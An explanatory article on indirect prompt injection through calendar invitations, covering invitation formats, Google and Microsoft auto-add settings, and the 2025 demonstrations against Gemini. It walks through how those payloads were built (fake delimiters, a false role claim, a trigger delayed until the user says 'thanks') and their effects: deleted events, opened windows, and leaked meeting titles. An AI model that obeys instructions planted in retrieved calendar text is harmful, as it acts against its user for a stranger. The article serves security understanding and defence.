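# Calendar invitations as a way to inject instructions into AI assistants

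## How a calendar invitation can instruct an AI assistant

A calendar invitation is a request to attend an event, sent from one account to another with the event's details. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send one, and many calendars display the event before that person has responded. Many people now let an AI assistant, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, read their calendar and tell them what is scheduled that day. The assistant then reads text that a stranger may have written, and if the text contains an instruction, the assistant may carry it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions, known as the payload, in content that an AI system reads on a user's behalf, so that the system acts for the attacker.

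### The parts of an invitation

The organiser is the account that creates an event and sends the invitation. In an attack, the organiser is the attacker. The guests are the people on the invitation list.

*RFC 5545 iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009) defines the common format that calendar programs use to exchange events. An event's title, location and description are all plain text. The title holds one short line, while the description has room for "lengthy textual descriptions" of the activity. Descriptions have always held instructions for people to read, such as the standard's own sample, which says that a design team "MUST attend this meeting" and should reply to the team leader.

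Google's *Events*, a reference page for software developers, shows how much of an event the sender controls in Google Calendar.

| Part of the event | What the sender can put there |
|---|---|
| Organiser | Nothing in an ordinary invitation: Calendar enters the sending account |
| Guests | Any valid email addresses |
| Guest's response | One of four fixed values; a new invitation normally starts at "needsAction", which means no answer yet |
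| Start and end | Any date and time |
| Repetition | A rule, such as daily or weekly |
| Title | Free text |
| Location | Free text |
| Description | Free text, which can include HTML, the markup language of web pages |

Payloads in calendar attacks are usually in the title or the description. The sender can also put up to 2,048 characters in the notes on how to join a video call.

### How an assistant answers "what is on my calendar today?"

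The language model behind an assistant writes replies from its context, which is all the text it has been given: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever software has fetched. It has no direct access to the user's calendar, so the user sets up a connector, which lets the assistant read or act on an outside account. The assistant then makes tool calls, which are requests for software to take a particular action, such as listing events or creating one.

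Google documents one such link in detail. Google's *MCP Reference* describes a server that sits between Calendar and an AI application and translates Calendar's responses into a form the application can use. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for these connections.) The setup guide, Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, covers other companies' assistants too, among them Anthropic's Claude. Its test question is "When is my next meeting with Ariel?", and the assistant answers by calling a tool named list_events. A question about today's calendar runs the same way:

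1. The user's question enters the context.
2. The model writes a tool call that asks for events between the start and the end of today.
3. Calendar returns the matching events, and the software adds them to the context.
4. The model processes the question and the events together, then either writes an answer or makes another tool call.

At the third step, the assistant receives much more than the user is likely to see. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, each returned event includes the title, description, location, organiser and every guest's response. An invitation the recipient has not answered is therefore marked as unanswered, but the tool has no setting to exclude it. The assistant can filter only by calendar, date, event type or search words. A user who asked for times and titles may see only those, even though the model has processed the full description of every entry, including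 the one from a stranger.

The assistant's tools and permissions determine what can happen at the fourth step. Google's server also offers tools to create, change and delete events and to respond to invitations, although the guide's setup steps grant only permission to read. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's connector requests more than read access to calendar entries, as well as a Gmail permission that covers reading, composing and sending mail. OpenAI describes the access as limited to information that the user's requests need, within the permissions of the Google account. But the user does not have to mention the calendar. When the connectors launched, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would "automatically reference them when relevant", as BetaNews reported in *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts*.

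### Why a model may follow text it has only retrieved

A conventional calendar program can display an event called "delete everything" without deleting anything, because its designers kept commands separate from data. A language model receives both as ordinary language in one context. Developers mark the difference with delimiters that show where retrieved text begins and ends, labels for its source, and plain-language warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. They can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but they cannot prevent it from doing so the way an operating system can prevent a program from opening a file.

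Some evidence suggests the same blurring happens inside a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared 300 samples of instruction text with 300 samples of user text in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and measured the distance between the two groups at five layers. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when two groups have the same distribution. It was about 0.61 where text enters the model, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell at each of the three later layers, the last of which is close to the output. The model partly separates the two kinds of text, then loses some of that separation before it produces output. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from one small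 model in compressed form and the samples were instructions and user messages rather than calendar entries. A smaller distance may also still be large enough for the model to distinguish the groups.

Companies train their models to do what a prompt asks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points out that most of this training, and most tests of it, assume the instruction is clearly separate from the material to work on. Real material contains to-do notes, formatting hints and leftover system messages, and the paper attributes many real failures to harmless text of this kind. An assistant could therefore mistake a colleague's note in an event description for an instruction, even when no attacker is involved.

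The idea that somebody might do this deliberately, from a distance, dates from 2023. Earlier work on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round the developer's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on innocent users, in which the attacker plants text where an application is likely to fetch it. They named this indirect prompt injection and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on assistants they built themselves with mock tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and memory.

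The planted instructions steered the models. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known rule-breaking prompt, but it followed such a prompt when the text came from a web page. In most cases the model also kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation. In one of the home-made assistants, a planted email led the model to look up the user's contacts and send them the payload. These were proofs of concept, with prepared content behind the mock tools, so they show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would succeed. The tools did not include a calendar, but the argument does not depend on the kind of document that carries the text.

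Researchers disagree about whether the gap can be closed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. He wrote that there is "no way to block" such attacks "as a class" and thought a solution would need new basic science. The 2026 survey gives a more hopeful assessment and lists designs worth pursuing, such as a separate policy program that decides which content may authorise an action. Because that check happens outside the model, the model doesn't have to tell instructions from data perfectly.

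Google's setup guide makes users partly responsible for avoiding hidden instructions. It warns that events from unverified sources may contain them and advises against asking an assistant to process those events. This advice is hard to follow with a calendar, because someone who asks what is on today is trying to find out which events there are and does not choose which ones the assistant reads.

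### Five steps from invitation to result

An attack through a calendar invitation runs through five steps:

1. Delivery: the organiser sends an invitation with a payload in its text.
2. Storage: the calendar keeps the event, payload included, under its date.
3. Trigger query: the user asks an ordinary question that makes the assistant read the event.
4. Unwanted action: the model follows the payload, either in what it writes or through a tool call.
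5. Result: something happens that the attacker wanted to cause or is able to see.

In an invented, harmless example, a gardening club that Maya has never heard of wants company for its Thursday plant-watering. It has only her email address, so it delivers its instruction by inviting her to an event called "Watering the ferns" at nine o'clock on Thursday. In the description, below the room number, the club adds a sentence asking any assistant that summarises the day to accept the invitation for her.

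No one has to do anything for the event to be stored. If Maya's auto-add setting lets the invitation appear before she responds, her calendar adds the event to Thursday and marks her response as "needsAction". She may or may not notice a line about ferns, and she carries on with her week either way.

On Thursday morning, Maya asks her assistant what is on today. Trigger queries are this ordinary. *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of Gemini by Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), gives the example "what are my next events?" The tool call returns her three real meetings and the fern club's invitation, along with all four descriptions. If the model treats the sentence in the club's description as part of its task, it makes a second tool call that accepts the invitation. The club can then see that Maya has accepted, although the assistant has shown her only a list of four appointments.

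No harm has come of it, but she asked only for information, and the assistant changed her calendar in a way an outsider can see. A different request in the same sentence could lead to exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. An attack can also work without a tool call. Greshake and colleagues also got Bing Chat to give false summaries of what it had found, and an attacker might want only a false statement about the day's meetings.

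The attack can fail at any step. The calendar may not add the invitation, Maya may delete it, or the model may report the strange sentence instead of following it. The connector may have read-only access. The assistant may also show a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the assistant carries it out. Google's calendar tools include hints that an application can use when deciding whether to ask the user first. For example, list_events is marked as making no changes.

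Researchers have also published longer breakdowns of such attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) covers attacks that use *promptware*, the researchers' word for prompts engineered to behave like malware. It divides them into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement (the spread to other systems and users), and actions on the objective. The paper presents the model as an aid to thinking and acknowledges that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. Everything from the club's invitation to Maya's question would fall under initial access, and the accepted invitation would fall under actions on the objective, leaving the five stages in between unused. The seven stages are more useful for attacks that continue after the first conversation, while the five steps describe in more detail the calendar's part,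 which is over before the model does anything wrong.

### How an invitation differs from an email

Email can also carry a payload, and Greshake and colleagues named it as a way to deliver one directly to a personal assistant. With either an email or an invitation, the sender needs the victim's address and has room for long free text. The two differ in what happens between delivery and reading.

An invitation may appear in the recipient's calendar, next to appointments they made themselves, without them opening anything, whereas an email sits in the inbox until someone opens it or asks an assistant about it. Newer mail also pushes an email down the list, so an assistant that looks at recent messages will soon stop reaching it, while an event keeps its place in the calendar until its date.

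The sender chooses the event's date, which affects when the assistant is likely to read the payload. An attacker interested in a particular day, such as the day of a board meeting, can schedule the event for that day weeks ahead. The date often doesn't need to be exact, because Google's list_events covers the next seven days when the user names no period, so a Monday request already returns an event on Thursday. A repeating event is even more likely to be read. The iCalendar standard includes an example that recurs every other day forever, and an invitation with such a rule would show up in the results for almost any question about the week. The organiser can also edit an event after sending it, unlike an email that has already reached someone's inbox.

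Leaving an event on the calendar for weeks can also work against the attacker, because the recipient has more time to become suspicious and delete it, and the organiser's name is visible throughout. Once a one-off event is over, the assistant no longer retrieves it when the user asks about the coming days. The payload then stays unread unless the user asks about the past.

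## How an unaccepted invitation reaches the calendar

The gardening club needed only Maya's email address to invite her. According to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*, guests don't have to use Google Calendar, and how the invitation reaches them depends on which calendar service they use.

A guest on another service, such as Apple's or Microsoft's, gets an email containing the event's data. That service then updates the guest's calendar according to its own settings. The same applies to people who use Google Calendar with an address from a different email provider.

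An event sent from one ordinary Google account to another can reach the guest's calendar without an email. According to *Create events*, a Google guide for software developers, a new event appears on every guest's main calendar, and guests get an email only if the organiser's software requests one. Since October 2018, Google has let that software notify every guest, only the guests on other services, or nobody. Google's example of a reason to notify nobody was a company moving its events to a new system.

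Someone using the Calendar website can also choose not to send emails. Google recommends sending them, but guests' calendars update either way unless a guest's auto-add setting prevents it.

A silent invitation suits an attacker because Maya would get no message that might make her wonder who the gardening club is, and a mail filter would have nothing to inspect. Google has restricted invitations from service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. Service accounts created on or after March 2, 2020 can invite guests only with an organisation's permission to act for its users. The restriction does not affect a person who sends invitations from an ordinary account.

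### What the invitation email contains

Three standards cover invitations sent by email. iCalendar describes the event. iTIP defines the messages that organisers and guests exchange about it, such as requests, replies and cancellations. *iCalendar Message-Based Interoperability Protocol (iMIP)* (Melnikov, 2010) sets out the rules for sending those messages by email.

An iCalendar event is a list of labelled lines. The gardening club's invitation would include these:

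| Label | Content in the club's invitation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| METHOD | REQUEST | Marks the message as an invitation |
| ORGANIZER | The club's email address | Identifies who may change or cancel the event |
| ATTENDEE | Maya's email address | Identifies the guest and can request a reply |
| DTSTART, DTEND | Thursday, from nine o'clock | Set the time |
| SUMMARY | Watering the ferns | Gives the title |
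| DESCRIPTION | The room number and the sentence for assistants | Gives the details |
| UID | A unique identifier | Lets a later message refer to the same event |

These lines go into a part of the email labelled "text/calendar". Melnikov recommends adding a human-readable version, because some email programs cannot process calendar data. The sample in the standard gives the time, place, organiser and title.

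According to CalConnect's *iMIP*, a guide from an industry group for calendar standards, the recipient's email or calendar program next finds the calendar part and parses it, splitting it into fields the program can use. The club's sentence is then the contents of the description field. If the service creates an event from those fields, the event is separate from the email and can remain on the calendar after a mail filter quarantines the email.

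The sender of an invitation email may not be the event's organiser, because guests can forward invitations. Melnikov therefore requires programs to read the organiser's address from the email's calendar part rather than infer it from the "Sender" or "Reply-To" line.

The standard relies on digital signatures to deal with forged invitations. The receiving program identifies who signed the calendar part of the message and compares the signer's address with the organiser's. If the addresses do not match, the program warns the user about the message and encourages them to ignore it. The program also checks that the signer is allowed to do what the message requests, since only the organiser may change or cancel an event. Under these rules, programs must not trust unsigned messages, although several of the standard's own sample invitations have no signature.

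A signature would not have stopped the gardening club's invitation to Maya. Signatures protect people from impostors by proving which address an invitation came from, but the club was the real organiser and wrote under its own name.

According to Melnikov, organisations in 2010 often kept calendar email within their own network and filtered it at the boundary. A service that accepts invitations from any address needs another way to select which ones to display.

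### Google's three auto-add options

In Google Calendar, the recipient makes that decision through the auto-add setting. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options:

| Option | When the event appears | Whether the recipient gets an email |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone | Straight away | Only if the organiser sends one |
| Only if the sender is known | Straight away for a known sender; otherwise after the recipient accepts | Always, if Calendar holds the event back |
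| When I respond to the invitation in email | After the recipient responds | Always, even if the organiser chose not to send one |

"From everyone" adds invitations sent directly to the recipient's address to their calendar, but if an invitation goes to a Google Group (a shared mailing list), each member has to respond to the email to add the event. A user can also let invitations sent to an alternative address appear on their main calendar, as Google's *Respond to event invitations* explains. A stranger who has only someone's old address may still reach the calendar that person uses now.

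A sender is known if they meet at least one of three conditions:

- they are in the recipient's contacts;
- they are part of the recipient's organisation;
- the recipient has interacted with them before.

The options predate the research on indirect prompt injection. Google's *Prevent unwanted invitations from being added to your calendar* (2021) introduced a choice between adding every invitation and adding only those the recipient had answered by email. Google left the stricter choice off by default, so strangers' events continued to appear unless a user changed the setting.

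The known-sender option followed on July 20, 2022. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) described it as a way to keep spam off the calendar, available to personal accounts as well as organisations. Li's *Google Calendar combating invite spam with ‘Only if the sender is known’* reported that it would roll out over the following weeks. Neither of Google's announcements mentions AI assistants. The problem at the time was clutter, and a spam event that nobody opened did little harm.

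In 2021, administrators had no control over the setting. Since the 2022 change, they have been able to choose a default for everyone in their organisation, though each user can override it. An administrator's change can take up to 24 hours to apply.

Changing the setting does not remove events already on the calendar, whether a user or an administrator makes the change. If Maya switched to a stricter option on Wednesday, "Watering the ferns" would still be there on Thursday unless she deleted it. Google has changed some of these controls since August 2025, but the three options are the basis for the attacks and defences that followed.

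#### What counts as an interaction

Google does not list the interactions that make someone a known sender. Accepting an invitation is one, because later invitations from the same sender then appear automatically. The recipient can also click "I know the sender" on an invitation.

Judging by Google's troubleshooting advice, Calendar seems to recognize known senders at least partly from a saved list of addresses, which may include people the user does not remember. If Calendar still labels a sender as unknown after an interaction, Google tells the user to check that their account allows Google products to save contact information when they interact with people. To reverse an accidental "I know the sender", the user deletes the person from a list called "Other contacts". Blocking someone in another Google product also makes that contact an unknown sender.

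#### What the sender may find out

Google warns that the known-sender option "might reveal to senders that they aren't in your contacts", but does not explain how a sender would find out. For most people, the concern is offending someone, such as a former colleague. An attacker could use the same information to guess that the event had not appeared and try to reach the person another way.

### How the options treat four senders

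Suppose Maya receives invitations from the gardening club, a colleague, someone she once exchanged emails with, and a friend in her contacts whose account an attacker has taken over. The table shows what happens to each invitation before she responds.

| Sender | From everyone | Only if the sender is known | When I respond to the invitation in email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Appears | Email only | Email only |
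| Colleague in the same organisation | Appears | Appears | Email only |
| Past correspondent | Appears | Appears, if Google recognises the earlier contact | Email only |
| Contact with a taken-over account | Appears | Appears | Email only |

The known-sender option works best against the stranger, as long as Maya does not accept anything. If she accepts one harmless invitation from the gardening club, the next one appears on her calendar without her approval. A patient attacker could therefore become a known sender by first sending an invitation with no payload, which Maya would have little reason to suspect.

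The rule treats all colleagues alike. In its 2022 announcement, Google described them as people in the same company domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. At a large university or company, this group may include thousands of people the recipient has never met. An attacker who takes over any of those accounts can place events on the others' calendars, even if the account's owner has never written to them.

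The result is least certain for a past correspondent, because it depends on what Google has saved. A stranger could also try to become known by sending Maya an ordinary question and waiting for her reply. Her reply would presumably count as an interaction, although Google's documentation does not confirm that one is enough.

The friend's account passes the test no matter who is using it, because the rule depends on Maya's relationship with the address, and the address is the same. A digital signature might not help either if the attacker also has access to the friend's signing key.

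Only the option to wait for Maya's response keeps all four events off her calendar. She would probably accept her friend's invitation, though, and answering Yes or Maybe in the email always adds the event to the guest's calendar.

Even then, the organiser can edit the description after Maya accepts, so her assistant may read text that she never approved. Google guarantees an email for each new invitation under this option, but it noted in the 2021 announcement that the guarantee does not cover updates. An organiser could send a harmless event, wait for a Yes, and add a payload without sending another email. This possibility follows from Google's descriptions of the settings, not from a published attack.

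Waiting for a response also makes ordinary scheduling harder, because a genuine meeting stays off the calendar until the guest finds the email and answers it. Google advises organisers to use another channel to remind people outside their organisation that they may need to respond by email. Someone who receives ten invitations a day from colleagues may prefer the known-sender option, even though it protects less against a taken-over account.

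### Whether software receives hidden invitations

By default, the Google Calendar API, which other programs use to read a calendar, does not appear to return events that are kept off the screen. Keeping an event off the screen would not help much if the assistant still received it.

A program requests events from Google Calendar through a method called events.list. The method leaves out hidden invitations unless the program sets the optional parameter showHiddenInvitations to True. Calendar can therefore keep an invitation in its records without displaying it.

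Google's reference does not define "hidden", but the term most naturally refers to an invitation that the auto-add setting has kept off the calendar. A discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker from about ten years ago supports this reading. A developer was investigating why some Google events did not appear in Thunderbird, Mozilla's email and calendar program. He assumed that the user had set the auto-add setting to "No", and said that Thunderbird's Google Calendar add-on did not send showHiddenInvitations, though doing so might have helped. This is one outside developer's understanding of an earlier version of the setting, so it is not conclusive.

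If Maya's setting is "From everyone", the API returns the club's event like any other, even if she hasn't answered the invitation. Neither events.list nor Google's list_events tool can filter events by response, so a developer who wanted to exclude unanswered invitations would have to remove them after retrieval, before passing the text to the model.

The method's search function offers little protection either. It matches words in an event's title, description and location, and in the names and addresses of its guests and organiser. If an assistant searches for a colleague's name, the results can include a stranger's event whose description mentions that colleague.

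Whether an assistant receives hidden invitations depends largely on the software between the model and the calendar. Google's Calendar server for AI applications, released as a developer preview in April 2026, gives the model no option to request them. Another company's connector could request them, and its developers might have a good reason, such as helping the user deal with unanswered invitations. The user might not know, because the request isn't visible to them.

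Under both of the stricter options, a user who shares their calendar can also choose to show all invitations, including those not yet on their own calendar, to people with permission to view or edit its events. Google describes this as helpful when someone else manages the user's invitations. If the person managing them uses an AI assistant, the assistant may have access to the stranger's text through the shared calendar, though Google does not specify what software receives in that case. People who can see only whether the user is free or busy do not get the event's details.

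When Calendar holds back an event, Google still sends the invitation by email, so an assistant with a Gmail connector can read the text there. If Maya asked whether she had any invitations to answer, the assistant would look for this kind of message. The stricter options still help, because a calendar entry stays on its date while an email moves down the inbox as new mail arrives.

### How Outlook and Microsoft 365 place unanswered requests

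Microsoft's calendars run on Exchange, its mail and calendar server, whose online version is part of Microsoft 365. Exchange normally adds a new meeting request to the recipient's calendar as a tentative entry before the recipient has answered. "Tentative" here means that Exchange has marked the time provisionally, not that the recipient has replied "maybe".

A background process called the Calendar Attendant adds unaccepted invitations to the calendar. Microsoft's *Set-CalendarProcessing*, a reference page for administrators, gives "AutoUpdate" as the default for user mailboxes. In this mode, the Calendar Attendant processes meeting requests and responses but does not accept meetings for the user. A related setting, also on by default, adds new requests to the calendar as tentative. When that setting is off, the Calendar Attendant only updates existing events.

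Most of the reference concerns resource mailboxes, which represent things like meeting rooms and company cars, and the command is effective only on those. The reference states directly that administrators cannot change "AutoUpdate" for a user. They once had more control, as Microsoft's *Enable or Disable the Automatic Processing of Meeting Messages* (2010) shows with an example that switches off the Calendar Attendant for a single employee.

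Administrators can no longer disable tentative placement on the server for ordinary users, according to michev.info's blog post *Disabling the AddNewRequestsTentatively option is no longer possible for User/Shared mailboxes*. The post adds that users should still be able to change the behaviour in their own email program, although that has drawbacks. Microsoft's reference lists no equivalent of Google's known-sender option for a user's mailbox, so Microsoft's default is closest to Google's "From everyone".

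By default, an Exchange resource mailbox, such as one for a meeting room, rejects meeting requests from outside the organisation. If it accepts bookings automatically, Exchange also deletes the body of the request and replaces the title with the organiser's name. These settings remove the sender's text from the two fields where attackers usually put a payload, although Microsoft does not present them as a defence against prompt injection. They do not apply to a person's mailbox, where the title and body are often the only way to find out what a meeting is about.

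## The 2025 demonstrations against Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Ben Nassi (Tel Aviv University), Stav Cohen (Technion) and Or Yair (SafeBreach, a security company) tested what an attacker could do once Gemini read a malicious calendar event. They reported their attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked them to wait 90 days while it prepared defences.

Nassi and colleagues presented the work that August at two security conferences in Las Vegas, first at Black Hat and then at DEF CON on August 10. Witts (2025) reported on the Black Hat talk in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes one demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment, where the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up and the boiler came on without the residents asking.

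### The setting and the attacker

The researchers attacked the public versions of Gemini on the web, in the mobile application, and in Google Assistant, the voice assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini. They used only their own accounts, acting as both attacker and victim. The results describe the assistants of early 2025, which ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. Google has described several layers of protection for Gemini, but Nassi and colleagues note that these either didn't work or weren't yet in place during the tests.

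The attacker needs the victim's email address and the ability to send an invitation, but no access to the model, special hardware or training in machine learning. A stranger's event appears only if the victim's auto-add setting allows it. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default, which does allow it, and that many plausible attackers know the victim, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is, or a former friend who plans a burglary.

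The victim also has to ask Gemini about their events and, in most of the attacks, then send another short message, such as "thanks". Security researchers often classify attacks by how many clicks they need from the victim. Nassi and colleagues could not decide between one and zero, because the victim does act, but only by doing something many people do several times a day.

### What "promptware" means

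On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair use *promptware* to mean the whole threat, from the payload's arrival to its effect. They distinguish it from three terms that people often use interchangeably with it. Indirect prompt injection is a way to deliver the payload. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something that its training or instructions forbid. Remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine, is one possible outcome. *The Promptware Kill Chain* excludes an ordinary software exploit against an AI application when the exploit bypasses the language model.

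Antivirus programs have long had difficulty detecting polymorphic malware, which changes its form from one copy to the next while doing the same thing. Malicious prompts pose a similar problem because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. A filter that recognises one published payload may therefore miss a paraphrase.

The researchers classify the attacks on Gemini as *targeted promptware attacks*. The attacker chooses the victim and the outcome in advance, then puts the payload in something they share with the victim, such as an invitation, email or document. The attacker can target another person simply by sending another invitation.

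### Five classes of attack

Gemini had a main model, the orchestrator, which talked to the user, planned how to meet each request and handed tasks to agents. Each agent was responsible for one service and had tools for it. The Calendar agent, for example, could list, create, change and delete events, while the Google Home agent could operate lights and heating. Nassi and colleagues sorted their attacks by how far the payload's effect spread among these components.

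| Class | What happens | Scenarios in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The payload enters the current conversation and changes what Gemini writes | Abusive content, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini saves an instruction in its "Saved Info", which carries over to later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the payload uses another of its own tools | Deleting or adding events |
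| Automatic agent invocation | Text from one agent leads Gemini to start a different agent | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, controlling lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on the phone | Starting a download, locating the user, streaming video, leaking meetings, leaking emails, a worm |

Every attack begins with short-term context poisoning, because the payload has to enter the conversation before it can affect anything else. The simplest attacks involve only this step. One invitation made Google Assistant read abuse aloud when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Another made Gemini recommend a Kickstarter project, with a link, after the user thanked it.

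The last class of attack lets an attacker use other apps' permissions. In the Zoom scenario, Gemini opened a link to the attacker's meeting, and Zoom streamed video of the user. These attacks worked only on Android because they needed the operating system to let the assistant open apps.

### How the payloads were built

The payloads were in the event's title, the part of an invitation a recipient is most likely to see. They were ordinary English sentences with some imitation markup, and they shared a three-part structure.

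The payloads began with text that imitated the end of the event list. A model receives a developer's delimiters as ordinary text, so words after a fake closing marker can seem to come from outside the list. Most of the payloads also ended with a fake marker for the start of the user's turn. This placed the attacker's sentences between the two markers, where a system instruction might plausibly go.

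The next part of the invitation's title was a false claim that the user had asked Gemini to take on a new role. Depending on the attack, this was a financial adviser, a detective, a smart-home agent or an opener of links. The role made the action that followed seem like part of the job, just as role-play has often helped people get round a chatbot's rules.

The third part made an action depend on the user's next ordinary reply. Gemini was to act only when the user wrote something like "thanks" or "great". In two of the attacks, almost any English word would trigger the action.

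The delay was a way around a safeguard in some assistants. They fix their plan before reading outside material and do not revise it afterwards, so a payload found midway cannot add a step. *The Promptware Kill Chain* explains that a delayed instruction avoids this restriction. When the user replies, the assistant makes a new plan, and by then the payload is already part of the conversation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had used delayed tool calls against Gemini's memory earlier in 2025, and Nassi and colleagues cite his work.

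The delay also affects what the victim notices, because the injected action happens only after they have received an answer about their meetings and thanked the assistant.

### Deleting an event

In this case, the researchers put the payload in the title of a meeting they scheduled with the victim. When the victim asked Gemini to read the week's events, the orchestrator started the Calendar agent, which fetched them, and the title entered the conversation with the rest of the event data. The title contained instructions for Gemini to play a detective and delete a random upcoming event other than that meeting.

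The paper's text suggests that Gemini deletes an event as soon as it reads the calendar. In the payload and the published screenshots, Gemini deletes the event only after the user thanks it. The researchers also used the same method to add an event to the calendar.

This attack used only the Calendar agent. The user had a good reason to start that agent, which came with tools for both reading and deleting events. A request to hear the week's events does not justify deleting one, but nothing in the system checked the deletion against the user's request.

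Because the payload did not delete the event that contained it, it could work again the next time the user asked about their week. Nassi and colleagues rate the harm as minor because a user can restore a deleted meeting, but this assumes the user knows which meeting was deleted. When the deletion is random, the user might not find out until a colleague asks why they are absent.

### Opening a window through Google Home

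Opening a window required both the Calendar agent and the Home agent, but Gemini's design included rules to isolate agents from each other. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent. Each agent also had a separate working context and passed only its output to the orchestrator. These rules were meant to prevent a hostile event that confused the Calendar agent from affecting other agents.

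The weakness was in the output. When a user asks for their events, the Calendar agent's output is the list of events, including the titles, and one of the titles was the payload. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user asked about their meetings, and the orchestrator started the Calendar agent.
2. The Calendar agent returned the events, with the payload among the titles.
3. The orchestrator answered the user and kept the payload in its own context.
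4. The user replied with a word of thanks.
5. The orchestrator followed the waiting instruction and started the Home agent, which sent the command to open the window.

The attack worked even though no agent started another agent or saw another's private context, because the injected text reached the one component with the authority to start everything else. An assistant can't avoid this by withholding the calendar output, since the user wants to know what their meetings are called. Nassi and colleagues recommend both restrictions among their defences, but their own experiment suggests that more is needed, such as a check on whether outside text prompted the action.

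The researchers used the same approach for the boiler and the lights. However, the payload printed for the lights in the paper's appendix contains the command to open the window, so it does not support the claim that the lights responded. The screenshots and Wired's account do support that claim.

Nassi and colleagues describe opening windows, and they rate the danger to safety as severe because a burglar could climb in. Wired instead describes window shutters rolling up. If the paper's experiment also used shutters, the attack exposed the room to view, which is the privacy harm the researchers also identify, but a burglar would still have had to get through the glass.

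An attacker can deliver this payload with just the victim's email address, but it works only if the victim has linked a connected window or boiler to Google Home and the command suits the device. The attacker would have to guess these details unless they knew the household well enough to find them out.

### Leaking six meeting titles

The exfiltration case used two invitations, and neither would have been enough on its own.

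The first title contained an instruction for Gemini to begin its answers about the calendar with a "source" link, followed by the usual list. The link led to a website that the researchers controlled, and its address included the names of the day's events. At this stage Gemini had only written the names into a link on the victim's screen, and nobody else had received them.

The second title contained an instruction that, when the user said "thanks", Gemini should open the link it had written earlier. The payload also included a false reassurance that Gemini had already opened a link for this user in a previous conversation.

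The user asked about their meetings, received the answer and thanked Gemini. Gemini's Utilities agent, which can open apps on an Android phone, then opened the link in the browser. A browser has to send a web address to a site to request the page. The site recorded the request, in which the researchers could read the titles of six invented test meetings, such as "secret meeting". The site did not have to send anything back or install anything.

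*The Promptware Kill Chain* borrows a test from the programmer Simon Willison that explains why this worked. Data can leak when an AI application combines exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. A calendar provides the first two because it returns strangers' events and the user's own in one list. The browser provided the third. Without the browser, the attacker could still have damaged the calendar but could not have read it this way.

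Splitting the attack across two invitations also makes each one look less suspicious. A filter that examined the first would find an odd request about formatting, and the second does not mention the calendar's contents. Nassi and colleagues do not explain why they split it, so they may have done it for convenience rather than to avoid detection.

A related attack used the browser to locate the user. Opening a web page reveals the device's IP address, which a site can use to estimate the device's location. The estimate is rough, at the level of a neighbourhood or town on the study's scale. The same payload made the phone begin downloading a file, although the researchers do not report that anything installed or ran.

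### Hiding the event behind "Show more"

A victim who saw a long event title full of instructions might delete the event. SafeBreach pointed out that an attacker can make this less likely by keeping the event out of sight. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the interface displays only five events and puts the rest behind a "Show more" button, so a sixth event can stay hidden while Gemini still processes its title.

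An attacker can fill the visible places by sending several harmless invitations along with the harmful one. On a busy day, the victim's own appointments might be enough to fill them.

Daily Security Review attributes the button to Calendar's interface, whereas Information Security Buzz attributes it to Gemini's. Information Security Buzz also treats the concealment as part of delayed tool invocation, but an attack could use either technique without the other. The button affects whether the user notices the payload, and the delay affects when Gemini acts on it.

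The invitation's title is still visible to anyone who clicks "Show more" or opens their calendar to that day. But someone who asks a voice assistant for their schedule has no list to inspect.

### What the researchers showed and what they argued

The paper's abstract reports 14 demonstrated attack scenarios, and the paper mentions video recordings of all 14. However, its detailed descriptions include demonstrations of only 11, ten using a calendar invitation and one using an email. The other three are supported by argument or by other people's work.

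| Scenario | Basis | Risk rating in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive content | Demonstrated with an invitation | High |
| Spam | Demonstrated with an invitation | Medium |
| Phishing | Argued from the spam demonstration | Very high |
| Disinformation through saved memory | Rehberger's earlier work | Low |
| Deleting or adding events | Demonstrated with an invitation | Medium |
| Opening windows | Demonstrated with an invitation | Critical |
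| Switching on a boiler | Demonstrated with an invitation | High |
| Controlling lights | Demonstrated with an invitation | High |
| Starting a download | Demonstrated with an invitation | Medium |
| Locating the user | Demonstrated with an invitation | High |
| Streaming video through Zoom | Demonstrated with an invitation and with an email | Critical |
| Leaking meeting titles | Demonstrated with two invitations | Very high |
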